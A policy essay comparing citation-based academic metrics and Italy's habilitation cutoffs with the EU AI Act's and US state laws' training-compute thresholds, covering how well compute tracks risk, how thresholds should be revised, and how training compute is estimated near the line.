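Researchers usually test whether metrics track quality by comparing them with expert judgment. *The Metric Tide* (2015), a British review by James Wilsdon and colleagues, did this for the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment in which expert panels give each submitted output up to four stars. The correlation between citations and stars was about 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The review concluded that metrics should support expert judgment and not replace it.

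Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, objected that the REF exists to judge institutions, not single papers. For each institution and field, they compared the share of outputs rated four stars with the share among the most-cited 10% for their field and year. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in five fields: economics, clinical medicine, physics, chemistry and public health. It was 0.86 in physics but only 0.39 in mathematics.

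Traag and Waltman also estimated how closely two rounds of peer review would agree. They had no repeat judgments, so they simulated a second round under low and high levels of disagreement. In physics, the metric differed from the panel by about as much as a second panel might have. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) supports this, finding that metrics and peer review agree about as well as two reviewers do in the fields it covers.

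Some high correlations in this literature mean very little. If two unrelated quality scores are both multiplied by the size of a university, the results can correlate at 0.7 to 0.8, because big universities score high on both. The correlation for mathematics rises from 0.39 to 0.96 when totals replace shares. Even so, results for the h-index are mixed. Traag and Waltman review an earlier study that used the h-index and total citations. It found correlations of about 0.7 in pharmacy and 0.4 in library science, and a negative correlation in anthropology.

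Metrics work better for institutions because random errors cancel out over many papers. If a citation score misjudges each paper by 10 points in a random direction, the average over 100 papers will be off by only about 1 point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, but errors that all run in the same direction do not shrink.

None of these studies concerns AI, but the statistical point also applies to AI regulation. A regulator who uses compute to decide whether one model needs scrutiny is like a committee judging one paper. Errors in the measure cannot average out, as they can when a ministry funds whole departments.

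### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations between compute and risk. Compute correlates with *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk.

The first link is strong. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss. As algorithms improve, reaching a given loss takes less compute.

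According to Erben and colleagues, training compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. This is enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but compute doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. They describe a small model whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. This unreliability is a problem for regulators, who tend to worry about particular tasks, such as helping with a cyberattack.

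The third link depends on things outside the model, including who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Suppose all three links had a correlation of 0.8, and each stage affected only the next. The correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The 0.8 is invented, but the example shows that compute can be a mediocre proxy for risk even when each link is strong.

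Compute also varies by field. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biology models generally use about 100 times less compute than general-purpose ones. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore no use for assessing them, much as an h-index cutoff from biomedicine is of little use for assessing a mathematician.

### Capability gains after pre-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text (*pre-training*), then refine its behaviour and abilities (*post-training*). Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU was drafting the AI Act. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because the rest was usually about 1% as large.

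Reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, has weakened that advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o, scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. However, o1 also spent longer on each answer. Reasoning training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

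A threshold on total training compute gives every operation the same weight. Suppose one model uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, all in pre-training. A second uses 8 × 10^24 in pre-training and 1.6 × 10^24 in reasoning training, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24. Only the first crosses the European threshold, though the second may well be better at mathematics.

Training compute may greatly understate a model's capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. But they expect that post-training would not let a small model skip several generations.

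*Distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, also weakens the link between compute and ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI notes that most policies count only the small model's own training run.

Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training ends. They can let it reason for longer, have it make several attempts and keep the best, or connect it to tools such as a web browser. The computation a model does in use is called *inference* compute, and none of the compute regimes Ansari surveyed attaches a duty to it. Erben and colleagues accept the omission because downstream companies adopt these techniques, so the techniques fall outside a rule aimed at model developers. That is a sensible reason not to hold the developer responsible for the computation, but it doesn't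 make training compute a better guide to what the model can do in use.

### The cases for and against compute

Heim and Koessler's strongest argument for measuring compute is that, with a given algorithm, a developer can't easily reduce compute without making the model weaker and so less risky. A developer can, however, lower a benchmark score without reducing the model's ability. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts. But Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want to use it only as a first filter.

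Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that people are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can justify choosing one threshold over another. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, occur in models far below the existing thresholds. Hooker would replace compute as the single measure with an index of several measures.

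Some of Hooker's evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it looks. One example is that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion. But parameters don't measure compute, since a small model trained on a great deal of text can use more operations than its size suggests. Llama 3 was also the newer model. The comparison shows that model size and old thresholds mislead, but it is weaker evidence on whether compute can rank models from the same year.

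Bommasani and colleagues see the main defect of compute as a measure in its failure to reflect how a model is distributed and adopted. A model that never leaves the laboratory and one that runs on 100 million phones can have the same training compute. They say that compute should not be used alone but may work as an initial screen that is easy to apply, a position close to Heim and Koessler's.

The dispute is mostly about what the regulator wants the list for. To pick a short list of leading models to examine, a regulator needs compute only to rank models roughly, and Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and it is getting worse as post-training and inference grow. The European presumption only has to identify leading models, since the Act's test is whether a model matches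 the most advanced ones. The American state laws rely more on compute as a guide to danger, because they exempt models below 10^26 operations and nobody looks at those models again.

### Revenue, spending and reach

Revenue is easy to establish before training starts, and accountants already check it, but it is a poor measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company-level thresholds because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Three months after their report, California put a $500 million revenue test into SB 53 to decide which developers bear the heavier duties. This may be consistent with their advice, because they also say that a revenue threshold may suit a law that aims to protect startups. But a legislature that uses revenue this way should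 not expect it to identify the riskiest developers.

Spending on training is closer to compute, and SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a $100 million test. It is unclear whether a spending test should include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and they report that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year. At that rate, $7 million would buy about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP after five years, so a fixed spending threshold would allow more compute each year without anybody deciding that it should.

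Reach means how many people or businesses use a model. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can consider this when it designates models. Heim and Koessler rate the number of users as a good guide to some risks, such as accidents, but a poor guide to others, such as the theft of a model before release. Nobody knows the number until after release, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may never know it.

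Heim and Koessler also discuss *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If matching a new model's performance with the older algorithms would take four times an older model's compute, the new model has four times the older one's effective compute. They think the measure is promising but advise regulators against using it for now, because it depends on a chosen performance test and so shares that test's weaknesses.

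### Five measures against five tests

In the table below, the rows for training compute and number of users start from Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of eleven possible metrics. The other rows are judgments from the evidence above. The largest departure from Heim and Koessler's ratings is on whether outsiders can check training compute. They rate this high, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that it may require monitoring the developer's computing resources, and Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

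| Measure, and what it stands for | Tracks what matters | Known early enough | Checkable by outsiders | Costly to manipulate | Comparable across cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact factor, for a paper's quality | Poor | Good | Good, with a database licence | Poor | Poor across fields |
| h-index, for a researcher's quality | Partial; depends on field | Poor for new researchers | Good, but databases disagree | Poor | Poor across fields and ages |
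| Training compute, for a model's danger | Partial, and weakening | Good | Partial | Partial; less compute costs ability, but later stages offer ways round | Partial; poor across types of model |
| Company revenue, for a model's danger | Poor | Good | Good | Good, if affiliates count | Partial; includes other business |
| Number of users, for a model's danger | Good for some risks, poor for others | Poor | Partial | Good | Partial; depends on who counts as a user |

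Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because company revenue has more good marks than anything else in the table but fails the most important test. The impact factor has a similar profile. It was available early and easy to look up, which may explain why promotion rules used it for so long, but it measured the wrong thing. Compute has some of the same attractions, but it tracks its target somewhat better than the impact factor does and is harder to manipulate.

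How much each test matters also depends on the duty. A rule about security during training can't use the number of users, because there are none yet. For a duty to report accidents after release, it hardly matters that this number becomes available late, and it is probably the best measure in the table.

A drafter who combines two measures has to choose between "and" and "or". SB 53 uses "and" for its heavier duties, while Europe's compute presumption and power of designation work more like "or". With "and", a developer is exempt if it falls below the threshold on the weakest proxy alone, which is a bad idea when that proxy is revenue and the aim is to find dangerous models. Using "or" brings in more harmless models, but that is tolerable when the threshold is only a trigger.

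## Setting the number and keeping it current

Italy based its cutoffs for professors on the records of people who already held the job. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP seems to come from the largest models of 2023. Both reflect a field at one moment, so they began to go out of date as soon as the field changed.

### Medians in Italy

A median splits a group in half, so about half of Italy's serving professors fell at or below each threshold. How strict the whole rule was depended on how the three indicators overlapped. Candidates in the sciences had to beat two medians out of three. Half of the serving professors would have passed if papers, citations and h-index always rose and fell together, and half would also have passed if the three were independent. Other patterns could in principle put the share anywhere from 25% to 75%. In the humanities, where beating one median was enough,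 the share would have been 50% if the indicators moved together and 87.5% if they were independent. A drafter who borrows this method should therefore work out how many existing good cases pass the complete rule.

A threshold set at the median of incumbents also tends to rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose five professors have 4, 8, 10, 14 and 20 papers, so the median is 10. Two candidates with 12 and 15 papers clear it and get jobs. The median of the seven is now 12, so a candidate with 11 papers, who would have passed in the first round, fails in the second.

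The method needs an accurate record for every incumbent. The Italian agency had to reissue its medians after errors, while candidates were using the published figures to decide whether to apply. From 2016 the authorities set new cutoffs without publishing how they had calculated them, so candidates could no longer tell whether half of serving professors met a cutoff or some other share did.

A threshold that rises as the field improves is a defect in a rule for academic careers, because a good researcher does not become worse when universities hire other good researchers. European lawmakers may want such a threshold for AI, because the test in the EU AI Act is whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

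### Hirsch's figures

Jorge Hirsch based his suggested h-values on the citation records of physicists. He divided each person's h-index by the number of years since their first paper. A ratio of about 1 marked a successful scientist, about 2 an outstanding one, and 3 or more a truly exceptional one. At a ratio of 1, a physicist reaches an h-index of 12 after twelve years and 18 after eighteen, which is roughly when American universities award tenure and full professorships.

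Hirsch called these values typical, and a typical value makes a poor minimum. If 12 is the median among physicists who get tenure, a department that made it a cutoff would reject half the people it had been promoting, much as Italy's medians excluded half of its professors. The figures also came only from physics, and h-indexes vary by field. Hirsch reported that scientists newly elected to the US National Academy of Sciences in 2005 had an average h-index of 44 in physics and astronomy and 57 in the biological and biomedical sciences.

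In a 2020 essay for *Physics and Society*, a newsletter of the American Physical Society, Hirsch wrote that he had come to believe the h-index could fail badly and have severe unintended consequences. He thought it favoured researchers who work within the accepted view, and pointed to his own dissent from the standard theory of superconductivity. His complaint was about the measure and how people use it, so a better cutoff would not have resolved it.

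### Where 10^25 came from

EU lawmakers reached their final agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March of that year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues say lawmakers "likely" chose 10^25 to capture models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. They were writing for the Commission's own research service, so if they had to guess, there is probably no detailed public derivation. Any figure somewhat below 2 × 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, so lawmakers probably chose 10^25 partly because it is a round number.

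That is a reasonable way to start a rule when the regulator has very few cases, but the number was then left unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest training runs go from matching a fixed threshold to exceeding it tenfold in about a year and a half.

### Reasons to lower the line and reasons to raise it

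Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports estimates of this gain ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. To keep covering every model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023, a regulator would need to lower its threshold after three years to 10^25 / 1.8^3 = 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on the slow estimate, or 10^25 / 5.3^3 = 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP on the fast one.

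Those answers differ by a factor of 25. The lower one is even below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. So efficiency gains are a sound reason to lower the threshold, but nobody can say by how much. Erben and colleagues note that measuring efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, and ask whether regulators could fund targeted experiments, in which researchers remove one technique at a time to see what it contributes.

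Lowering the threshold also brings in old models, which are weaker than new ones trained with the same compute. A rule could exclude them by date of development. Erben and colleagues mention this option but dislike its complexity. When abilities spread to smaller models, they would prefer to use other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

The strongest practical reason for raising the threshold is that regulators can't examine many models. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers were due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If a thorough evaluation took five people three months, an assumption made only for illustration, the unit could form seven teams and evaluate 28 models a year if it did nothing else. According to Epoch AI, about two new models a month crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024,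 or 24 a year. At that rate, new models would take up nearly all of the unit's capacity, leaving little for re-evaluating older ones. Lighter evaluations would let the unit cover more models.

A regulator with limited capacity can ration evaluations without raising the threshold for every duty. It could require a short notice from every developer with a model above 10^25 and evaluate only the largest or most unusual models. The case for a higher threshold is stronger if the regulator must do substantial work on each model that crosses it, or if the duties are expensive for the provider.

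Erben and colleagues' other reason for raising the threshold is that society adapts. A model that was dangerous when it appeared may become less so, because other AI models help to defend against it or because institutions have prepared. Adaptation is harder to measure than staff numbers, and people who want lighter rules can easily claim it has happened. Erben and colleagues do tie it to evidence, arguing that if evaluations keep finding little risk in models above the threshold, the threshold is probably too low.

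Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion article, proposed a similar procedure. A regulator would set the threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and the expected compute of GPT-5, test every model above it for dangerous abilities, and raise it if the tests found none. But a clean result soon goes out of date, because developers can improve a model after testing it, and a regulator that raised the threshold after one round of tests might never look at models between the old and new thresholds again.

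Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the regulator's goal. A regulator who wants to spot new abilities early needs to cover only the largest training runs, so the threshold should rise as those runs grow. One who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as smaller models gain that ability. Erben and colleagues list this choice as an open question for policymakers, then recommend using the threshold to identify models at the frontier.

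The text of the AI Act supports them. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP today is very unlikely to match the most advanced models, so a presumption that it does is wrong in most cases, and the provider has to rebut it. The American state laws do not compare a model with the most advanced ones, and a model that can contribute to a disaster does not become safer because a rival has trained a larger one. For those laws, the efficiency argument is more serious, because each year more capable models can be trained below their fixed threshold of 10^26 operations.

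### Counting the models above each line

Erben and colleagues advised the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They thought the lower threshold covered too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they wanted the rule to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also recommended that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with technical experts, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast efficiency is rising. These are outside opinions, and Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

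Secondary reports differ on how many models were already over 10^25, with some giving 12 and others more than 30. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models. By a count of the names, they come from 12 developers, which may explain the smaller number. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they are over it.

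Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, and the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Eight models have no numerical estimate. Even if all eight were above 10^26, the total would be ten.

The recommended threshold of 10^26 was too high to catch the top 10 to 20 models in mid-2025, as intended. Among the 25 models with estimates, the tenth largest is at 3.6 × 10^25 and the twentieth at 1.2 × 10^25, so the threshold needed to be between those figures. A threshold of 10^26 makes more sense for a year or so later, since laws take time to change and models keep growing.

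Under Epoch AI's projection, the range of 10 to 20 would have lasted for part of 2026. In the median scenario, about 10 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection counts only notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, or mattered historically. It treats several versions built on one big training run as a single model.

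| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending levels off | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: spending booms and spreads | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Raising the threshold by another factor of ten only delays the problem. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP start to appear about a year after those above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

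The number of models above 10^25 is harder to update. If two new models a month had kept passing that threshold after June 2025, there would be about 69 by December 2026. This extrapolation is probably low if the number of new models per month has risen. Erben and colleagues' projection for August 2026 had error bars so wide that its top end was about two thousand models.

Only the companies and a few regulators know how much compute was used to train the leading models, so outsiders can't replace the extrapolation with a real count. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that companies have not published the training compute of any leading model, and that almost none of the leading models from the past year has even a rough outside estimate.

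The older counts aren't exact either. Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores when it lacks better information. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. For Inflection-2.5, the developer's statement that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute implied 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because the model outperformed an earlier one that had used that much. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a modest change in method could remove nearly a fifth of the list.

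### Ways of revising a line

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by *delegated act* "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and that the European Parliament or the member states can block but not rewrite. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles in six months, so the Commission would have to set the threshold for the models it expects when the act takes effect.

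This method is much faster than passing a new law. Its weakness is that the Commission has to act only "when necessary", and nothing forces it to decide that a change is necessary. The Act mentions algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons for a change, but it doesn't say whether to raise or lower the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because smaller runs can reach a given ability, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computation makes larger runs common.

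Article 51 sets no deadline for delegated acts on the compute threshold, though lawmakers could have included one. The 2026 amendments, whose text appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, require the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on the overlap between the Act's rules for high-risk systems and other EU product laws.

Fixed review dates give developers notice and make it obvious when regulators fail to act. But developers can also plan around a known date, for instance by delaying a training run until after a review that they expect to raise the threshold. Changing the threshold during a training run, which typically takes two to six months, also causes problems. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, keep an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs, and perhaps set a minimum interval between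 changes. Someone also has to act on a review's findings. California's annual review of SB 53 ends in a recommendation, and the legislature would still have to change the number.

A threshold can also move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Before February 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3, the threshold would have jumped to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and many other models would have become exempt because a competitor had released a model trained with more compute. Only six models on Epoch AI's list would have remained above the threshold.

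Using the trend across many models would smooth out such jumps. But a threshold based on the size of the largest runs would still ignore efficiency gains, and Erben and colleagues consider this the most serious problem. Such a threshold also gives companies a reason to disclose strategically. A leading developer could announce an enormous run to raise the threshold and free its own smaller models from regulation.

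If companies disclose nothing publicly, the regulator could calculate the threshold from confidential notices. Outsiders would then be unable to check it, as happened with the Italian cutoffs after 2016.

For these reasons, Erben and colleagues lean tentatively towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body that could adjust the threshold when the evidence changes. This body would build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks, but it would need more money and staff, and companies would have less warning of changes. A unit of 36 people that has just begun enforcing the rules may have little time for continuous assessment.

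Expiry is not among the methods they compare, but drafters use it in other laws. The threshold would lapse on a set date unless the regulator renewed it with reasons, so an outdated number could not stay in force through neglect. But if the European threshold lapsed because nobody acted, no model would be presumed to carry systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate each one. It would be safer for the number to move to a default on the expiry date, such as the old figure doubled for every six months since it was set. Companies could plan around that default, and the regulator would have to justify any departure from it.

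### What the Commission has done

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief member states on the update in September 2025. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, whose two models are estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would exclude both. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, so industrial interest was not the only motive.

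In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by 9 April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and people expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

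The amendments of July 2026 did not change the threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it since. When the Commission gained the power to fine providers in August, the threshold was therefore still one set with the models of 2023 in mind. If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.4-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data, they will be more than 250 times larger at the end of 2026 than when GPT-4 was released.

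## Deciding cases close to the line

Officials apply thresholds to measurements, and measurements contain errors. A professor with three times the required citations is over the threshold no matter who counts, and so is a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Near the threshold, the choice of database or counting method can decide the case.

### The same candidates in two databases

Di Iorio, Peroni and Poggi (2019), in *Open data to evaluate academic researchers*, recomputed the numerical test for the 2016 Italian habilitation in computer science with data that anyone can download. Candidates still had to meet two of three thresholds. The official agency took its figures from two commercial databases, Scopus and Web of Science. For 518 applications for full professor, Di Iorio and colleagues listed each candidate's publications from the CV, from the free bibliography DBLP, and from both together.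 They then counted citations in an open index and compared the results with the official thresholds.

The open data matched the official pass-or-fail result for 59% of applications with either list alone and for 68% with the combined list. In nearly all the mismatches, the candidate had passed officially but failed on the open data. With the combined list, this happened to about 164 candidates, while only two who had failed officially passed on the open data.

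Missing citations explain much of the gap. Elsevier, which publishes several leading computer science journals, did not make its reference lists public at the time, so the open index had no citations from its articles. The two sources agreed on 94% of candidates for journal articles alone, but on only 58% for citations. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an agency sets a threshold with one database and somebody measures candidates with a less complete one, rather than how much two good databases disagree.

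Lowering the citation and h-index thresholds by 20% to 30% brought the results closer together, but no single correction could fix them because candidates lost very different shares of their citations in the open data. One candidate kept 417 of 1,144 citations (36%), while another kept 197 of 1,939 (10%). The second candidate also dropped from 33 journal articles to 8 and from an h-index of 18 to 7. This candidate had easily cleared all three official thresholds but failed on the open data.

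The paper's table of thresholds almost certainly swaps the rows for full and associate professors. It lists 5 articles, 118 citations and an h-index of 6 for full professors, and 8, 216 and 8 for associate professors. Higher figures for the junior rank are odd but possible, since Marzolla found 15 disciplines in the first round where the associate medians were at least as high on every indicator and higher on one or more. But the same candidate, with 8, 197 and 7, would pass all three thresholds listed for full professors, and Di Iorio and colleagues report a failure. The candidate fails all three against 8, 216 and 8, so the reported results fit the corrected table. Di Iorio and colleagues also use 5, 118 and 6 as the associate values elsewhere.

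### Errors in the record and in the formula

In 2012, Italy's agency gave candidates some benefit of the doubt by using whichever of the two commercial databases showed more citations for each paper. But some applicants had no subscription and could not check their own data, and the database companies had no obligation to fix errors before the deadline. Marzolla also found that one committee qualified an applicant as full professor of obstetrics and gynaecology but refused to qualify the same person as associate professor, probably because the associate professor application was missing many publications.

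The formula could also produce strange results from accurate data. Marzolla calls one the paradox of "academic twins". Suppose Alice and Bob have written 22 journal articles together since 2005, and Bob also published an uncited conference paper in 2002. Alice's scientific age is 8, which the agency raises to the minimum of ten, so her 22 articles count as 22. Bob's scientific age is 11, so his count as 22 × 10 / 11 = 20. If the threshold is 21, Alice clears it and Bob does not, although he has published everything she has plus one more paper. Marzolla describes the adjustment as raising Alice's score, while the printed formula lowers Bob's, but Bob scores lower either way. Leaving an old paper off the list, by accident or on purpose, could therefore raise a candidate's score.

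In 30 disciplines in the humanities and social sciences, one of the three medians for full professor was zero, because at least half of the serving professors had no publications of the type it counted. Candidates in these fields had to exceed only one median, so a single book or article of the right type was enough to pass the numerical test, and a clerk who overlooked it could change the result.

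Of the applications that met the numerical requirement, 52.8% succeeded, compared with 9.2% of those that did not. In 69 disciplines, nobody below the line qualified. Marzolla warns that meeting the requirement may not have caused the difference, since candidates with better indicators may have been stronger anyway. The averages also include people far from the line on both sides, so they probably overstate the difference in success rates between candidates one citation apart on opposite sides of it.

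According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Universities*, the habilitation led to more than 2,500 appeals to the regional administrative court in Lazio and the Council of State between 2013 and 2024, compared with 45 over appointments of professors and 179 over those of research fellows. The newspaper doesn't break the appeals down by cause, so some appellants may have disputed a number and others a committee's judgment. The habilitation also dealt with far more people than those appointments did. It qualified over 71,000 in six rounds. If the first round's success rate held throughout, there were about 166,000 applications, and about 1.5% of them led to an appeal. That share is small, but 2,500 court cases are still a heavy burden.

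Rounding adds a smaller problem. Clarivate now publishes impact factors to one decimal place, so a journal at 15.04 is listed at 15.0. A university that pays a bonus for articles in journals above 15 has to specify which figure it uses. The same question arises under the AI Act, because providers report compute to two significant digits. The presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, but a model at 1.04 × 10^25 appears in the notice as 1.0 × 10^25.

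### Two counts of one training run

No public database records training compute, so developers have to estimate it. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their *utilisation*, the average share of peak speed they achieved. The architecture method, for most large language models, multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training *tokens* (the fragments of words that make up the text) and then by six. Erben and colleagues explain that six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards to make a prediction takes about two, and working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four.

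Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total that Meta states. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which allows for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

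The hardware method starts from the chip time used in training, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a web page that reproduces Meta's description of the models, gives as 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. This is equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most Meta used at once. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format Meta used, so at full speed the total would be 30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15, or 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP. This is above the threshold in the American state laws, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The hardware method matches the architecture method's 3.8 × 10^25 only if the chips averaged about 34% of full speed.

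Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, which would put the total between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10^25, or 11% to 26% above the architecture method's result. Breakdowns explain little of this gap. Faults, software bugs and maintenance interrupted the run more than 400 times, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. The chip-hours may also include work after pre-training or idle time.

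None of this changes Meta's position, because every realistic figure is between 10^25 and 10^26. It would matter for a model nearer a threshold. The Commission's annex includes an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. If the chips have a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and run at 50% utilisation, the total is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the 10^23 that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. At 46% utilisation, it would be just under.

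Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A provider with a model near 10^25 could have one estimate above the threshold and one below it. Looking up a chip's peak speed for the wrong number format can cause a larger error. Chips typically do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, so the estimate would be off by a factor of two.

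### What belongs in the count

Better records would not settle some disagreements, because they are about definitions. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used for all activities intended to improve a model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission considered a complete list impossible and asks providers, as a general rule, to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and exploratory research.

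*Synthetic data* is training material that an AI model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is public, since public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. The count includes discarded material, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data, because other developers could reuse it and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the preamble suggests counting it. If training a model takes 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and generating private synthetic data for it takes another 0.2 × 10^25, the Commission would count 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues would count 0.9 × 10^25.

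When a small model is distilled from a larger one, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Erben and colleagues also leave it out, but they count the compute the larger model uses to produce answers for the small one to learn from. Under either approach, a small model that takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train can stay below the European threshold even if the larger model took ten times as much.

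Counts of training compute differ most for models that developers assemble from existing ones. Suppose a provider combines ten models, each trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. The Commission tells providers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build in, which appears to give 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component's compute, 0.9 × 10^25, because they think combining models adds little ability beyond that of the components. They admit that developers could hide operations this way, but had seen no evidence of it.

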